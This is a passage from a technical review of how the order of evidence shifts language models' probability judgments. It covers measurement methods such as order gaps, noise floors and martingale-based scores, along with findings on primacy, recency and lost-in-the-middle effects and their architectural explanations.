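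Four reports can be arranged in 24 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million, so most experiments can test only a sample of them. Paruchuri and colleagues used six orders per question and found that three orders revealed most of the answer changes that six did. They fixed the orders in advance and used the same ones for every model.

The amount of evidence should stay constant within a comparison, because it can change the result. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), moving evidence from the front to the back changed the output log-odds by −0.26 at an evidence count of 50 and by +1.47 at 150. This resembles weak primacy at 50 and strong recency at 150. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* reports that the predictions of both a Qwen and a Llama model varied more across orders as the number of passages grew.

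### Step 3: Ask for a probability and convert it to log-odds

The experimenter can ask for the agent's judgment after each report (step-by-step) or only after the last one (end-of-sequence). In step-by-step mode, the agent may stick to earlier answers that remain in the conversation. To avoid this, the experimenter can copy the conversation after each report, ask the question in the copy, and then discard the copy. Comparing runs that keep the answers with runs that discard them shows how much the agent's own answers contribute to the order effect.

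The agent's decision is worth recording as well as its probability, because a small difference in belief does not guarantee the same decision. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) rearranged the evidence in medical cases, which changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. The study also compared the models' beliefs at a point where both versions of a case had supplied the same evidence. For all but one model, the beliefs were similar on average, yet 6.2% to 20.6% of the final outcomes differed. Some of those differences may be run-to-run noise.

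### Step 4: Compute the order gap and the position weights

Suppose the agent's final probability is 0.62 when the favourable reports come first and 0.74 when they come last. In log-odds, these are 0.49 and 1.05:

order gap = 0.49 − 1.05 = −0.56

The negative sign means recency. Moving the favourable reports to the end multiplies the odds by about 1.7.

The gap gives the direction of the effect but not which positions cause it. For that, the experimenter can fit a weight to each position:

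final log-odds = starting log-odds + w(1) × e(1) + w(2) × e(2) + …

Here e(k) is the effect, measured alone, of whichever report is in position k, and w(k) is the weight of that position. If every weight is 1, the model is simply adding up the reports. Two orders provide only two equations, so they can determine only two weights, such as one for the first half and one for the second. With the four reports from step 1, the equations are:

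- favourable first: 1.8 × early weight − 1.0 × late weight = 0.49
- favourable last: −1.0 × early weight + 1.8 × late weight = 1.05

Solving gives an early weight of 0.86 and a late weight of 1.06, so a report counts about 23% more in the second half than in the first.

Estimating a separate weight for each of the four positions takes at least four suitable orders. Rotations may not be enough. In this example, the four rotations of the favourable-first order provide only three independent equations. A regression on twenty random orders would usually estimate the weights and show how well the equation fits. Another approach is to move one item through otherwise neutral text. Igoe and colleagues placed the same finding first, fourth, seventh or last in a series of ten.

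The equation assumes that a report's weight depends only on its position. Sarnoff's experiments suggest that, at least for some people, a conflicting item has more effect after a run of items that agree with each other. If the equation fits badly, the experimenter can add a term for whether a report contradicts the ones before it.

### Step 5: Compare the gap with the noise floor

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Paruchuri and colleagues warn that commercial services may do this even when temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, is set to 0. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran unchanged tests and found variation even when the provider's recorded system version stayed the same. The experimenter therefore has to run each order several times, preferably alternating between orders so that an unannounced model update does not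 affect only one of them.

Noise differs greatly between models. When Jhang asked identical questions twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. A 12-point difference between two single answers, such as 0.62 and 0.74, would therefore be unremarkable for Qwen3-8B but about five times the average for gpt-6.1-sol.

If the noise is normally distributed, Jhang's figures for Qwen3-8B and gpt-6.1-sol correspond to standard deviations of about 0.39 and 0.09 in log-odds near the probabilities in the example. The standard error of the order gap is the standard deviation times √(2/n), where n is the number of runs per order. The table shows the 95% interval around a measured gap of −0.56.

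| Runs per order | Noisy model (standard deviation 0.39) | Steady model (standard deviation 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.64 to +0.52 | −0.81 to −0.31 |
| 5 | −1.04 to −0.07 | −0.67 to −0.44 |
| 10 | −0.90 to −0.21 | −0.64 to −0.48 |

With one run per order, the noisy model's interval includes zero, so the gap could be noise, but with ten runs per order, noise alone is an unlikely explanation. The experimenter has to estimate the standard deviation from the runs, which makes the intervals somewhat wider when there are few runs. If there are many random orders, the experimenter can instead use a permutation test to check whether noise alone could explain the differences between them. The test repeatedly shuffles the order labels among the runs and counts how often the shuffled data vary between orders at least as much as the real data do.

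However, even a thousand runs on one set of reports measure the order effect only for that set. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) resampled questions and repeated runs separately to see how much each contributed to the uncertainty in rankings that use AI judges. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of questions. Once each order has several runs, writing more sets of reports is therefore usually better than adding more runs.

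The noise floor also matters when experimenters count changed answers. Paruchuri and colleagues counted a question as flipped if its six answers were not all the same. On medical questions with retrieved evidence, Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 20% of questions when the order varied and on 11% when it stayed the same. For Gemini-Flash 3, the figures were 21% and 15%. So more than half of the apparent sensitivity to order was present without any reordering. Subtracting the same-order rate from the varied-order rate gives a rough estimate of the extra flips due to order. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for AI judges, comparing their consistency across paraphrased prompts with their consistency when the same prompt is repeated.

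### What can distort the result

**Answers near 0 or 1.** Log-odds grow without limit in size as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Answers of 99% and 99.9% differ by less than one percentage point but by 2.3 in log-odds, four times the gap in the example. An answer of 100% has no finite log-odds, and if the experimenter replaces it with 99%, the gap depends partly on that arbitrary choice. Extreme answers are common. In seven of Jhang's setups, 14% to 42% of direct answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. The best remedy is to choose evidence that keeps the agent's answers well away from 0 and 1.

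Jhang also tried asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them. This made extreme answers less common in all 15 setups, but it also reduced the average response to new information by 43% in Qwen3-8B and 68% in OLMo-2-7B. So in small models, this method could hide the effect the experimenter is looking for.

**Round numbers.** Models often state probabilities in multiples of five percentage points. A five-point step is 0.21 in log-odds between 60% and 65%, but 0.75 between 90% and 95%. Rounding can therefore hide a real order effect or make a tiny one look large. Jhang's two small local models left their stated probability unchanged after 16% to 29% of new sentences, which may partly reflect rounding. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers provide a finer scale, where they are available.

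**Bias among answer options.** An agent may favour option A over option B whatever they contain. A constant bias cancels out of the order gap, but it can push answers toward 0 or 1. A bias that depends on which report comes just before the options may not cancel. The experimenter should vary the order of the options independently of the evidence and score the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. The benchmark BayesBench varies the order by rotating the options. When Paruchuri and colleagues scored answers by content, reordering the options alone changed the chosen content on an average of 36% of questions, including changes due to noise.

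An agent that runs its own searches may open all the reports in one order but stop after two in another. Its final beliefs then rest on different evidence, so a difference between them does not show that order changed how it weighed the same evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Qwen3-8B usually submitted a diagnosis so early that only seven of its cases could be used to compare beliefs. The experimenter should log what entered the context window and whether the software later shortened or summarised it. Supplying every report directly avoids the problem. Discarding incomplete runs afterwards is riskier, because the order may have affected which runs were complete.

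In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they were asked about likelihoods before or after they were asked about prior and posterior beliefs. An experimenter who wants to know how strong the model considers each piece of evidence should therefore ask in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't change the beliefs being measured.

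### The martingale property

When the experimenter can't rearrange the evidence, for instance because only records of past runs are available, several tests can still detect bad updating from a single order. Most rely on the martingale property, which says that a rational person's expected future belief equals their present belief. Someone who expects to become more confident should therefore raise their confidence now.

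Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.60 that a supplier is sound. The next report will be favourable with probability 0.8 if the supplier is sound and 0.4 if it isn't, so the overall chance of a favourable report is 0.64. By Bayes' rule, the belief will rise to 0.75 after a favourable report and fall to 0.33 after a critical one:

0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.33 = 0.60

If the agent discounted critical reports and lowered its belief only to 0.50, its expected belief would be 0.66. An observer could then predict a rise before seeing the report.

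An agent can pass this test and still show order effects. For example, suppose an agent estimates the probability that a machine will pass its next test, and moves that estimate 20% of the way toward 1 after a pass and 20% of the way toward 0 after a failure. From 0.60, it moves to 0.68 after a pass and 0.48 after a failure. It expects a pass with probability 0.60, so its expected next estimate is 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.60, and it satisfies the martingale property exactly. But if it starts at 0.50, a pass followed by a failure takes it to 0.48, while a failure followed by a pass takes it to 0.52. The later result has more influence, which is a recency effect.

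An agent can also fail the test without having an order effect. If it counts every report twice, its beliefs will swing too far and later tend to reverse, which violates the martingale property. But its final belief will be the same whatever order the reports arrive in, because the doubled terms add up to the same total.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. They gave each model a series of random results, such as 50 coin flips, and had it generate more results one at a time, adding each to the input for the next. The generated results add no outside information, so a Bayesian model's average prediction should not drift.

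Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner when they generated 25 more coin flips, though GPT-4 often did not. Departures were more frequent when they generated 100 more. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the Bayesian range on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so on a simple medical task written in words. The models were therefore not exact Bayesian reasoners, but Falck and colleagues did not test whether they gave more weight to early or late results. That would require shuffling the results the models received.

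Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in one sequence, with the model's earlier answers visible each time. They read the probability of each option directly from the model, which avoids rounding and sampling noise. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

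The drift lowered accuracy on one set of commonsense questions. Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its repeated answers. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt at the start brought accuracy back to 78%. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones also reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues gave the models no new evidence, so their test cannot detect primacy or recency among documents. But step-by-step experiments can use the same idea as a control by repeatedly asking for the model's belief without adding any reports. If the belief still changes, the experimenter should not attribute all the change in the main experiment to the reports.

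### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a single number. They collected many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the earlier belief doesn't predict the change. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

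The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read each reasoning step and estimated the belief it expressed. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for debates about values. A score of 0.103 means that if one belief starts 50 points above another, the difference grows by about 5 points per reasoning step. Results were more mixed when two copies of a model debated each other.

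In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero tended to make less accurate predictions. This suggests the score can be used to detect poor reasoning even when nobody knows the right answer. But He and colleagues studied how models reasoned about information they already had, not how they responded to new documents. The positive scores resemble anchoring on a first opinion and do not show that the model gives the first document too much weight. The score can also be zero despite strong recency, as with the agent that moves 20% of the way toward each result.

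The score is hard to interpret when the initial beliefs are poorly calibrated. Suppose events that a model rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time. Good evidence will lower those beliefs on average, which can produce a negative score even if the model responds to the evidence correctly. Initial beliefs that are too cautious can likewise produce a positive score.

Measurement noise causes another problem, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out mathematically. If the first reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, even if the belief itself hasn't changed. A rational agent would then receive a negative score:

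expected score = −noise variance / (variance of true beliefs + noise variance)

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected score is −0.06. He and colleagues' average for forecasting is positive and smaller in magnitude, so independent noise could not have produced the entrenchment they measured and would have made it look smaller.

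Akke and colleagues correct the score by predicting each change in belief from the reading taken just before the two readings that define the change. The noise in that earlier reading is independent of the noise in the other two, so it does not bias the result. On a simulated rational agent, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002, which was not detectably different from zero.

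In a second test, the researchers compared how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, a rational agent's expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in p(1−p), where p is the probability it assigns to "yes". In the supplier example, both are 0.04. If beliefs move more than this on average, the agent is overreacting, although noise again inflates the measured movement unless the researchers correct for it.

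Akke and colleagues applied both corrected tests to five leading models that chose chemistry and biology experiments and received the results in batches. All five overreacted to new data, especially the first batch. This may be compatible with the apparently opposite finding of He and colleagues, because the tasks were different. A model may become more entrenched in its opinion when it reasons without new evidence and still overreact when new data arrive. Overreaction is also different from recency, because a model could overreact equally to every batch. To distinguish the two, researchers still need to give the model the same data in another order.

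### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient tests whether a model's updates agree with its own estimates of how strong the evidence is. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculated two quantities for each item of evidence:

- expected update = log of (probability of the evidence under hypothesis 1 / probability under hypothesis 2)
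- observed update = log-odds of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 after the evidence − log-odds before it

The coefficient is the correlation between the two across many examples. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare and that it is Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers read all the probabilities directly from the model, using a separate instance for each, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

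The study covered models from five families, GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5, on 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation history. The coefficient generally increased with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. However, all the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none had been further trained to act as an assistant.

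A model can also have a high coefficient even if its updates are far too small, because correlation measures only whether stronger evidence produces larger updates. A model that always moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires would still have a coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also reported the slope of observed updates against expected ones, which was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in their main comparison. All the models they tested moved less than their own likelihoods implied.

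Imran and colleagues calculated their coefficient from tests that each contained only one item of evidence, so it can't detect order effects among several documents. An experimenter could adapt it by placing the same item early in some sequences and late in others, then calculating the slope separately for each position. A steeper slope for late items would indicate a recency effect.

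## How models weight early and late documents in a single prompt

The simplest setting for these measurements is a single prompt that contains every document and asks for one answer. Even there, an order gap can have two different causes. Suppose a model reads ten reports about a supplier, and the critical one lowers its belief less from fifth place than from first. The model may have failed to find the report among the others, or it may have found it and given it too little weight. The average result looks the same either way:

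average weight at a position = chance of finding the report there × its weight when found

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that the model overlooks the report half the time and otherwise uses it correctly, or that it always finds the report but counts it at half strength. Individual answers would help distinguish the two. In the first case, the model would react fully to some reports and not at all to others, and in the second, it would react by about half every time.

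### A test that separates finding from weighting

The most direct test is to ask the model to list every report, and the side each one supports, before it judges. If the fifth report is missing from the list, the model failed to find it. If the list is complete but the judgment still changes with the order of the reports, the problem is how the model weights them.

However, the list changes the experiment because it repeats the evidence right next to the answer. The experimenter should therefore ask for the list in one copy of the conversation and the judgment in another, then compute the order gap for the cases with a complete list.

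A document may have no effect on a model's judgment even if the model can list it when asked. An experimenter can check by removing the document and seeing whether the model's belief changes. Asking the model which document mattered most is a poor substitute. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* compared the two methods on 200 questions, and on only 26% of them, Llama-3.1-70B named the document whose removal changed its belief most.

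### Finding a passage

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came near the beginning or the end, a pattern that became known as "lost in the middle". Their inputs had at most about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Later researchers who used inputs of around 100,000 tokens did not find the pattern.

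Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, attribute the disagreement to how full the context window is. They gave six open-weight models short problems padded with irrelevant text, so that the input filled between 6% and 100% of each model's window. The relevant passage came first, in the middle or last. When the input filled up to about half the window, the models did worst with the passage in the middle. Beyond that, accuracy with the passage first fell to the level of the middle position or below, while accuracy with the passage last held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B reasoned best when the passage came last and worst when it came first.

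The same model can therefore appear to miss information in the middle or at the beginning of its input, depending on the input's length. Ten short reports fill little of a large context window, so this kind of failure is more likely to explain order effects in long research sessions than in short experiments.

Veseli and colleagues also tested retrieval separately from reasoning. One problem states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining the two facts. Depending on the model, reasoning accuracy was 72% to 82% when the retrieval answer was right and 35% to 52% when it was wrong. When the retrieval answer was right, the position of the passage made much less difference to reasoning accuracy, and for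 some models almost none.

Most of the position effect in these problems thus came from models failing to find the passage. The rest may have the same cause, because the questions had two possible answers and a model that guessed would pass the retrieval check half the time. But each problem had only one relevant passage, so the experiment can't show how models weigh documents that disagree.

Telling a model which passage is relevant does not necessarily help it answer correctly. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) gave two models 5 to 15 passages per question and labelled the one relevant passage with a score of 1 and the rest with 0. Accuracy was lower with these correct labels than with no labels in all five languages they tested.

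### Weighting documents that disagree

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* introduced GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages that each argue for one side. The study first recorded each model's answer without any documents and treated that answer as the model's prior belief. It then supplied balanced sets of supporting and opposing documents in both orders.

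The models were more likely to keep their prior answer when the documents that agreed with it came first. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer in that order, a net difference of at most about 35 questions in 1,000. This primacy effect is far weaker than the effects Xiao and Yu found in agents with a search tool.

The 3.5% difference may not come from weighting. In a related test on conflicting documents, the models detected the conflict about 90% of the time but identified which side each document supported only about 76% of the time. Misreading documents at that rate could produce a difference of this size. Repeating the comparison on only the sets that a model labels correctly would show how much of the effect is due to weighting.

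The study also concluded that step-by-step reasoning doesn't correct such biases, because it changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. This is weak evidence because the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had answered, so the first answer was in the context and could have influenced the second. Large changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average.

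#### One finding in four positions

Igoe and colleagues ran a cleaner test in October 2026. They gave the model ten findings, one of which clearly supported a hypothesis, and moved that finding between four positions, from first to last. The other nine were neutral and stayed in the same order. Using 256 cases in each of three fields of biology, they compared the model's belief when the key finding came first with its average belief for the other three positions.

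The table shows the difference in decibans, where a positive number means the finding had more effect when it came first. The last column converts this difference into the probability a model would give if its answer would otherwise have been 0.50. Ibis0 is the researchers' name for three versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B that they trained to forecast results.

| Model | First position minus later positions | 95% interval | Probability instead of 0.50 |
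|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 0.51 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 0.48 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 0.48 |

Four of the seven models gave the finding more weight in earlier positions (primacy), two gave it slightly more weight in later positions, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable effect. Order therefore had little effect on either commercial model in this task. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, weight shifted toward later positions by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. The Ibis0 result is stronger evidence because the interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero.

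Averaging the three later positions hides some of the pattern. In the Ibis0 version without reasoning, the finding had about as much effect when it came last as when it came first, so this model underweighted the middle positions.

The two forms of the belief-adjustment model predict different results here. Neutral findings neither support nor oppose the hypothesis, so in the evaluation form they should leave the belief unchanged, and the position of the key finding shouldn't matter. In the estimation form, each neutral finding would pull the belief back toward the middle, so a strong finding should have much less effect if nine neutral ones follow it. None of the language models showed a recency effect close to that strong. The small effects of position in GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 fit the evaluation form better.

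However, the experiment contained no opposing evidence. A model that gives one strong finding almost the same weight in every position might still be affected by order when the prompt contains both a favourable and a critical report, as in GroupQA.

#### News articles in six orders

The third study, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, measured what a model wrote instead of what it concluded. It grouped 120 news articles about abortion into 40 sets of three articles of similar length, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of each set.

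The study used three automatic measures to compare each overview with its source articles. On BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, articles scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher when placed first than when placed second or third. Scores for the second and third positions did not differ detectably. Position accounted for about 4% to 7% of the variation in these scores. The other two measures, overlap in wording and factual consistency with the source, showed no significant effect of position after correction for multiple tests.

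The first article therefore seems to have had a little more influence on the content or framing of the overview. This could happen even if the model didn't favor that article's position, because an overview that covers three articles in the order received may introduce the topic in the terms of the first and still represent all three positions fairly. Researchers could test for bias by showing the overviews to readers, or to another model, and measuring whether the order of the sources changed the readers' opinions. The study covered only one model and one topic.

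### The argument that transformers must favour early text

People may show primacy because their attention fades, but a language model doesn't get tired. One proposed explanation for primacy in models is the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of them. In a transformer, every token gathers information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention, and the network repeats this in dozens of layers.

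Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that the causal mask biases models towards the beginning of the text. The mask lets each token gather information only from itself and earlier tokens. They argue that the effect compounds across layers because, from the second layer on, the tokens that a late token draws on have already absorbed information from the beginning. Early text therefore reaches the end of the prompt by many more routes than late text does.

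For example, suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. The first attends only to itself, the second to itself and the first, and the third to all three. The middle column of the table shows how much each token contributes to the final state of the third, which the model uses to predict the next word.

| Layers | Attention only | Each token also keeps half of its own state |
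|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The three tokens contribute equally to the last token's output after one layer, but the first token accounts for 79% of it after three layers. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network with only masked attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text's content.

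Both premises are true of the usual text-generating models. But the conclusion also requires that nothing else in the network counteracts the effect, and real transformers have residual connections, which carry each token's state forward and add the new information to it. The right-hand column of the table includes a simple version of these connections. With two or three layers, the first and last tokens now count most and the middle one least.

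In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared both versions of the theory with real models. They measured how strongly a small change at each position affected the model's next word, in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The attention-only version predicted far too much influence at the beginning. To match the measurements, its predicted influence would have to shift by an average of 62% of the prompt's length. Including residual connections, with strengths measured in each layer, reduced this to 9%. The measured influence was often U-shaped, meaning it was higher at the beginning and end of the prompt than in the middle.

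This U-shape doesn't require training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The trained version kept the broad U-shape but also had sharp peaks of influence where one document ended and the next began. The opening lines of each document may therefore have extra influence wherever the document appears in the prompt.

The theory gives the most influence to the first and last tokens of a prompt, which are the two ends of the U. In an agent's prompt, the first token usually belongs to the instructions and the last to the question or to a marker that opens the answer, so neither is evidence. The theory's predictions for the first and last documents, which lie between those tokens, are less extreme.

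### Position encodings and training data

Transformers also need a way to represent the order of words, and some common position encodings make each token attend more to nearby text. In the simplest kind, the attention weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−m) with each additional token of distance, where m is a fixed number. This favours late text within each layer, while the causal mask favours early text across layers. Wu and colleagues calculate where the two forces balance:

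distance of greatest influence = number of layers / (e^m − 1)

With 32 layers and m = 0.1, text about 300 tokens before the end has the most influence. The earliest text would therefore count most in a 200-token prompt, and the last few hundred tokens would count most in a 5,000-token prompt. The same network could show primacy with a few short reports and recency with many. Real models are more complicated than the formula, which leaves out residual connections. Most also now use rotary encodings, which weaken distant connections more gently.

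Training data also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the networks did not do worse in the middle than at both ends. They did when the answer was always first or last during training and the network had position encodings. In the MIT News article *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, Xinyi Wu says the beginning and end of a sentence are often more important, so a bias that suits ordinary writing may hurt a model's ranking or retrieval of documents.

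In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) produced different position biases in the same architectures by changing only the training task. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that learned to repeat the whole list in any order usually started from the beginning. Models that learned to repeat only the last few words recalled the end of the list best. The GPT-2 models that learned both tasks recalled the two ends better than the middle. The Llama model that learned both made almost no errors, but it began its answers from either end.

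Training data may also explain order effects in summarisation. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) shuffled the input documents for an earlier generation of summarisation models and found a significant change in summary quality on only one dataset. The documents in that dataset were partly sorted by relevance, so models trained on it may have learned to rely on the earlier ones.

#### Models that read in both directions

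If the causal mask causes primacy, models without one should not show it. Salvatore and colleagues tested this with T5, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another writes the answer. T5 learned the same word-list task but showed no primacy. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time from left to right, showed strong primacy.

This supports the first premise more than the second. Reading in one direction seems to matter, but the recurrent network lacks a transformer's stack of masked attention layers, so its primacy must arise in some other way. T5 also differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask. Wu and colleagues made a tighter comparison by removing the mask from otherwise identical small networks. Without a mask or position encodings, the networks had no way to favour a position. With position encodings but still no mask, they learned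 to favour both ends if the training data did, so removing the mask does not guarantee that a model treats all positions equally.

A causal mask does not guarantee primacy either. Menschikov and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer with a causal mask, did best when the relevant passage came late. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) removed meaning by using prompts of random tokens in which one token kept recurring. It measured which of the earlier continuations each model was most likely to repeat, averaged over 5,000 prompts. Mistral-7B favoured late continuations, while Falcon-Mamba, which does not use attention, favoured early ones. Across seven models, the direction of the bias did not depend consistently on whether the model was a transformer.

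### Does a bias in attention imply a bias in judgment?

In these theories, influence measures how much a model's output changes when the text at a given position changes. This differs from the weight of evidence, because it does not show whether the text raises or lowers the model's belief, or how much the belief should change. Chowdhury does not claim that influence tracks retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave its link to performance for future work.

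Many transformers direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, called attention sinks, even when those tokens mean very little. When Salvatore and colleagues disabled the layers with strong sinks, the models lost their primacy effect when recalling a whole list of words, so the sinks affect behaviour. But the GPT-2 models also became worse at recalling the rest of the list. The sinks apparently helped these models use the entire input, not just the words at the beginning.

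The best evidence on judgment comes from the three Ibis0 models, which all started from the same Qwen3 network, with the same causal mask, number of layers and position encoding. One showed the strongest primacy in the experiment, one showed weak primacy, and one favoured later positions. This suggests that the architecture does not determine the direction of the bias.

The differences must come from how the researchers trained the models and how the models gave their answers. The classifier, which had the strongest primacy, produces a number from the final state of the last token without writing anything first. A model that reasons in writing can restate an early or middle finding just before its answer, where it is easy to use. This could explain why reasoning reduced primacy, though Igoe and colleagues did not test this. They could check whether reasoning reduces primacy most when it mentions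 the key finding.

The architecture is therefore a good reason to expect some position bias, especially when a model answers immediately, but it doesn't reliably predict the direction or size of that bias. Even a measurement on the right model may not hold when the model answers in a different way. Putting the key finding first increased the weight Ibis0 gave it when reasoning was switched off, but decreased it when reasoning was switched on.

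## Evidence over several turns, and when the agent is asked

People who judge a case after each piece of evidence tend to give too much weight to what they heard last. In Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial, the order of the two sides had no detectable effect on participants who answered only after each side's block of evidence. Researchers have also varied when they ask language models for a judgment.

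However, asking after each piece of evidence changes more for an agent than for a juror. The agent's earlier answers normally stay in its context window, and the documents are spread over separate messages. If step-by-step and end-of-sequence modes give different results, either change could be responsible.

### The timing of the question

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether the timing of a query affects language models the way it affects people. Many models showed position biases opposite to the human ones. The biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

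This goes against the belief-adjustment model, which predicts that in short, simple tasks people show recency when they give a judgment after each item and primacy when they give only one at the end. The reverse would be primacy when an AI model answers after every item and recency when it answers once at the end.

Both parts of that reversed pattern would have a plausible explanation. A model that answers repeatedly has its first answers in the context and may stay consistent with them, which would favour early evidence. If a model answers only once, the latest evidence is closest to the question, and some models rely more on claims in that position. These explanations are conjecture, and Cekinmez and colleagues describe the mechanism behind such judgments as poorly understood. Comparing runs that keep the model's answers in the context with runs that discard them would test the first explanation.

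The result for newer models is a reason not to assume that order effects will fade as models improve. It does not necessarily conflict with the single-prompt test by Igoe and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable effect of position and Claude Opus 5 showed only a slight one. That test placed one strong finding among neutral ones and asked a single question, so the models never had to revise an opinion they had already given.

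### Strong evidence first or last

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave language models evidence over three rounds, drawn from real criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings cover 1674 to 1913. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the evidence from each transcript and rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted guilt. The items most favourable to conviction came first in one condition, and the order was reversed in the other.

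After each round, the model stated its belief about guilt and chose to convict or acquit, so this was step-by-step mode. The six models were two Llama 3 models (8B and 70B), GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.

The models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, and their conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as primacy, in which the models discount weak later evidence when it contradicts a conclusion they have already reached. The difference between the conditions persisted even when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' rule and not to let the order of the evidence affect their beliefs.

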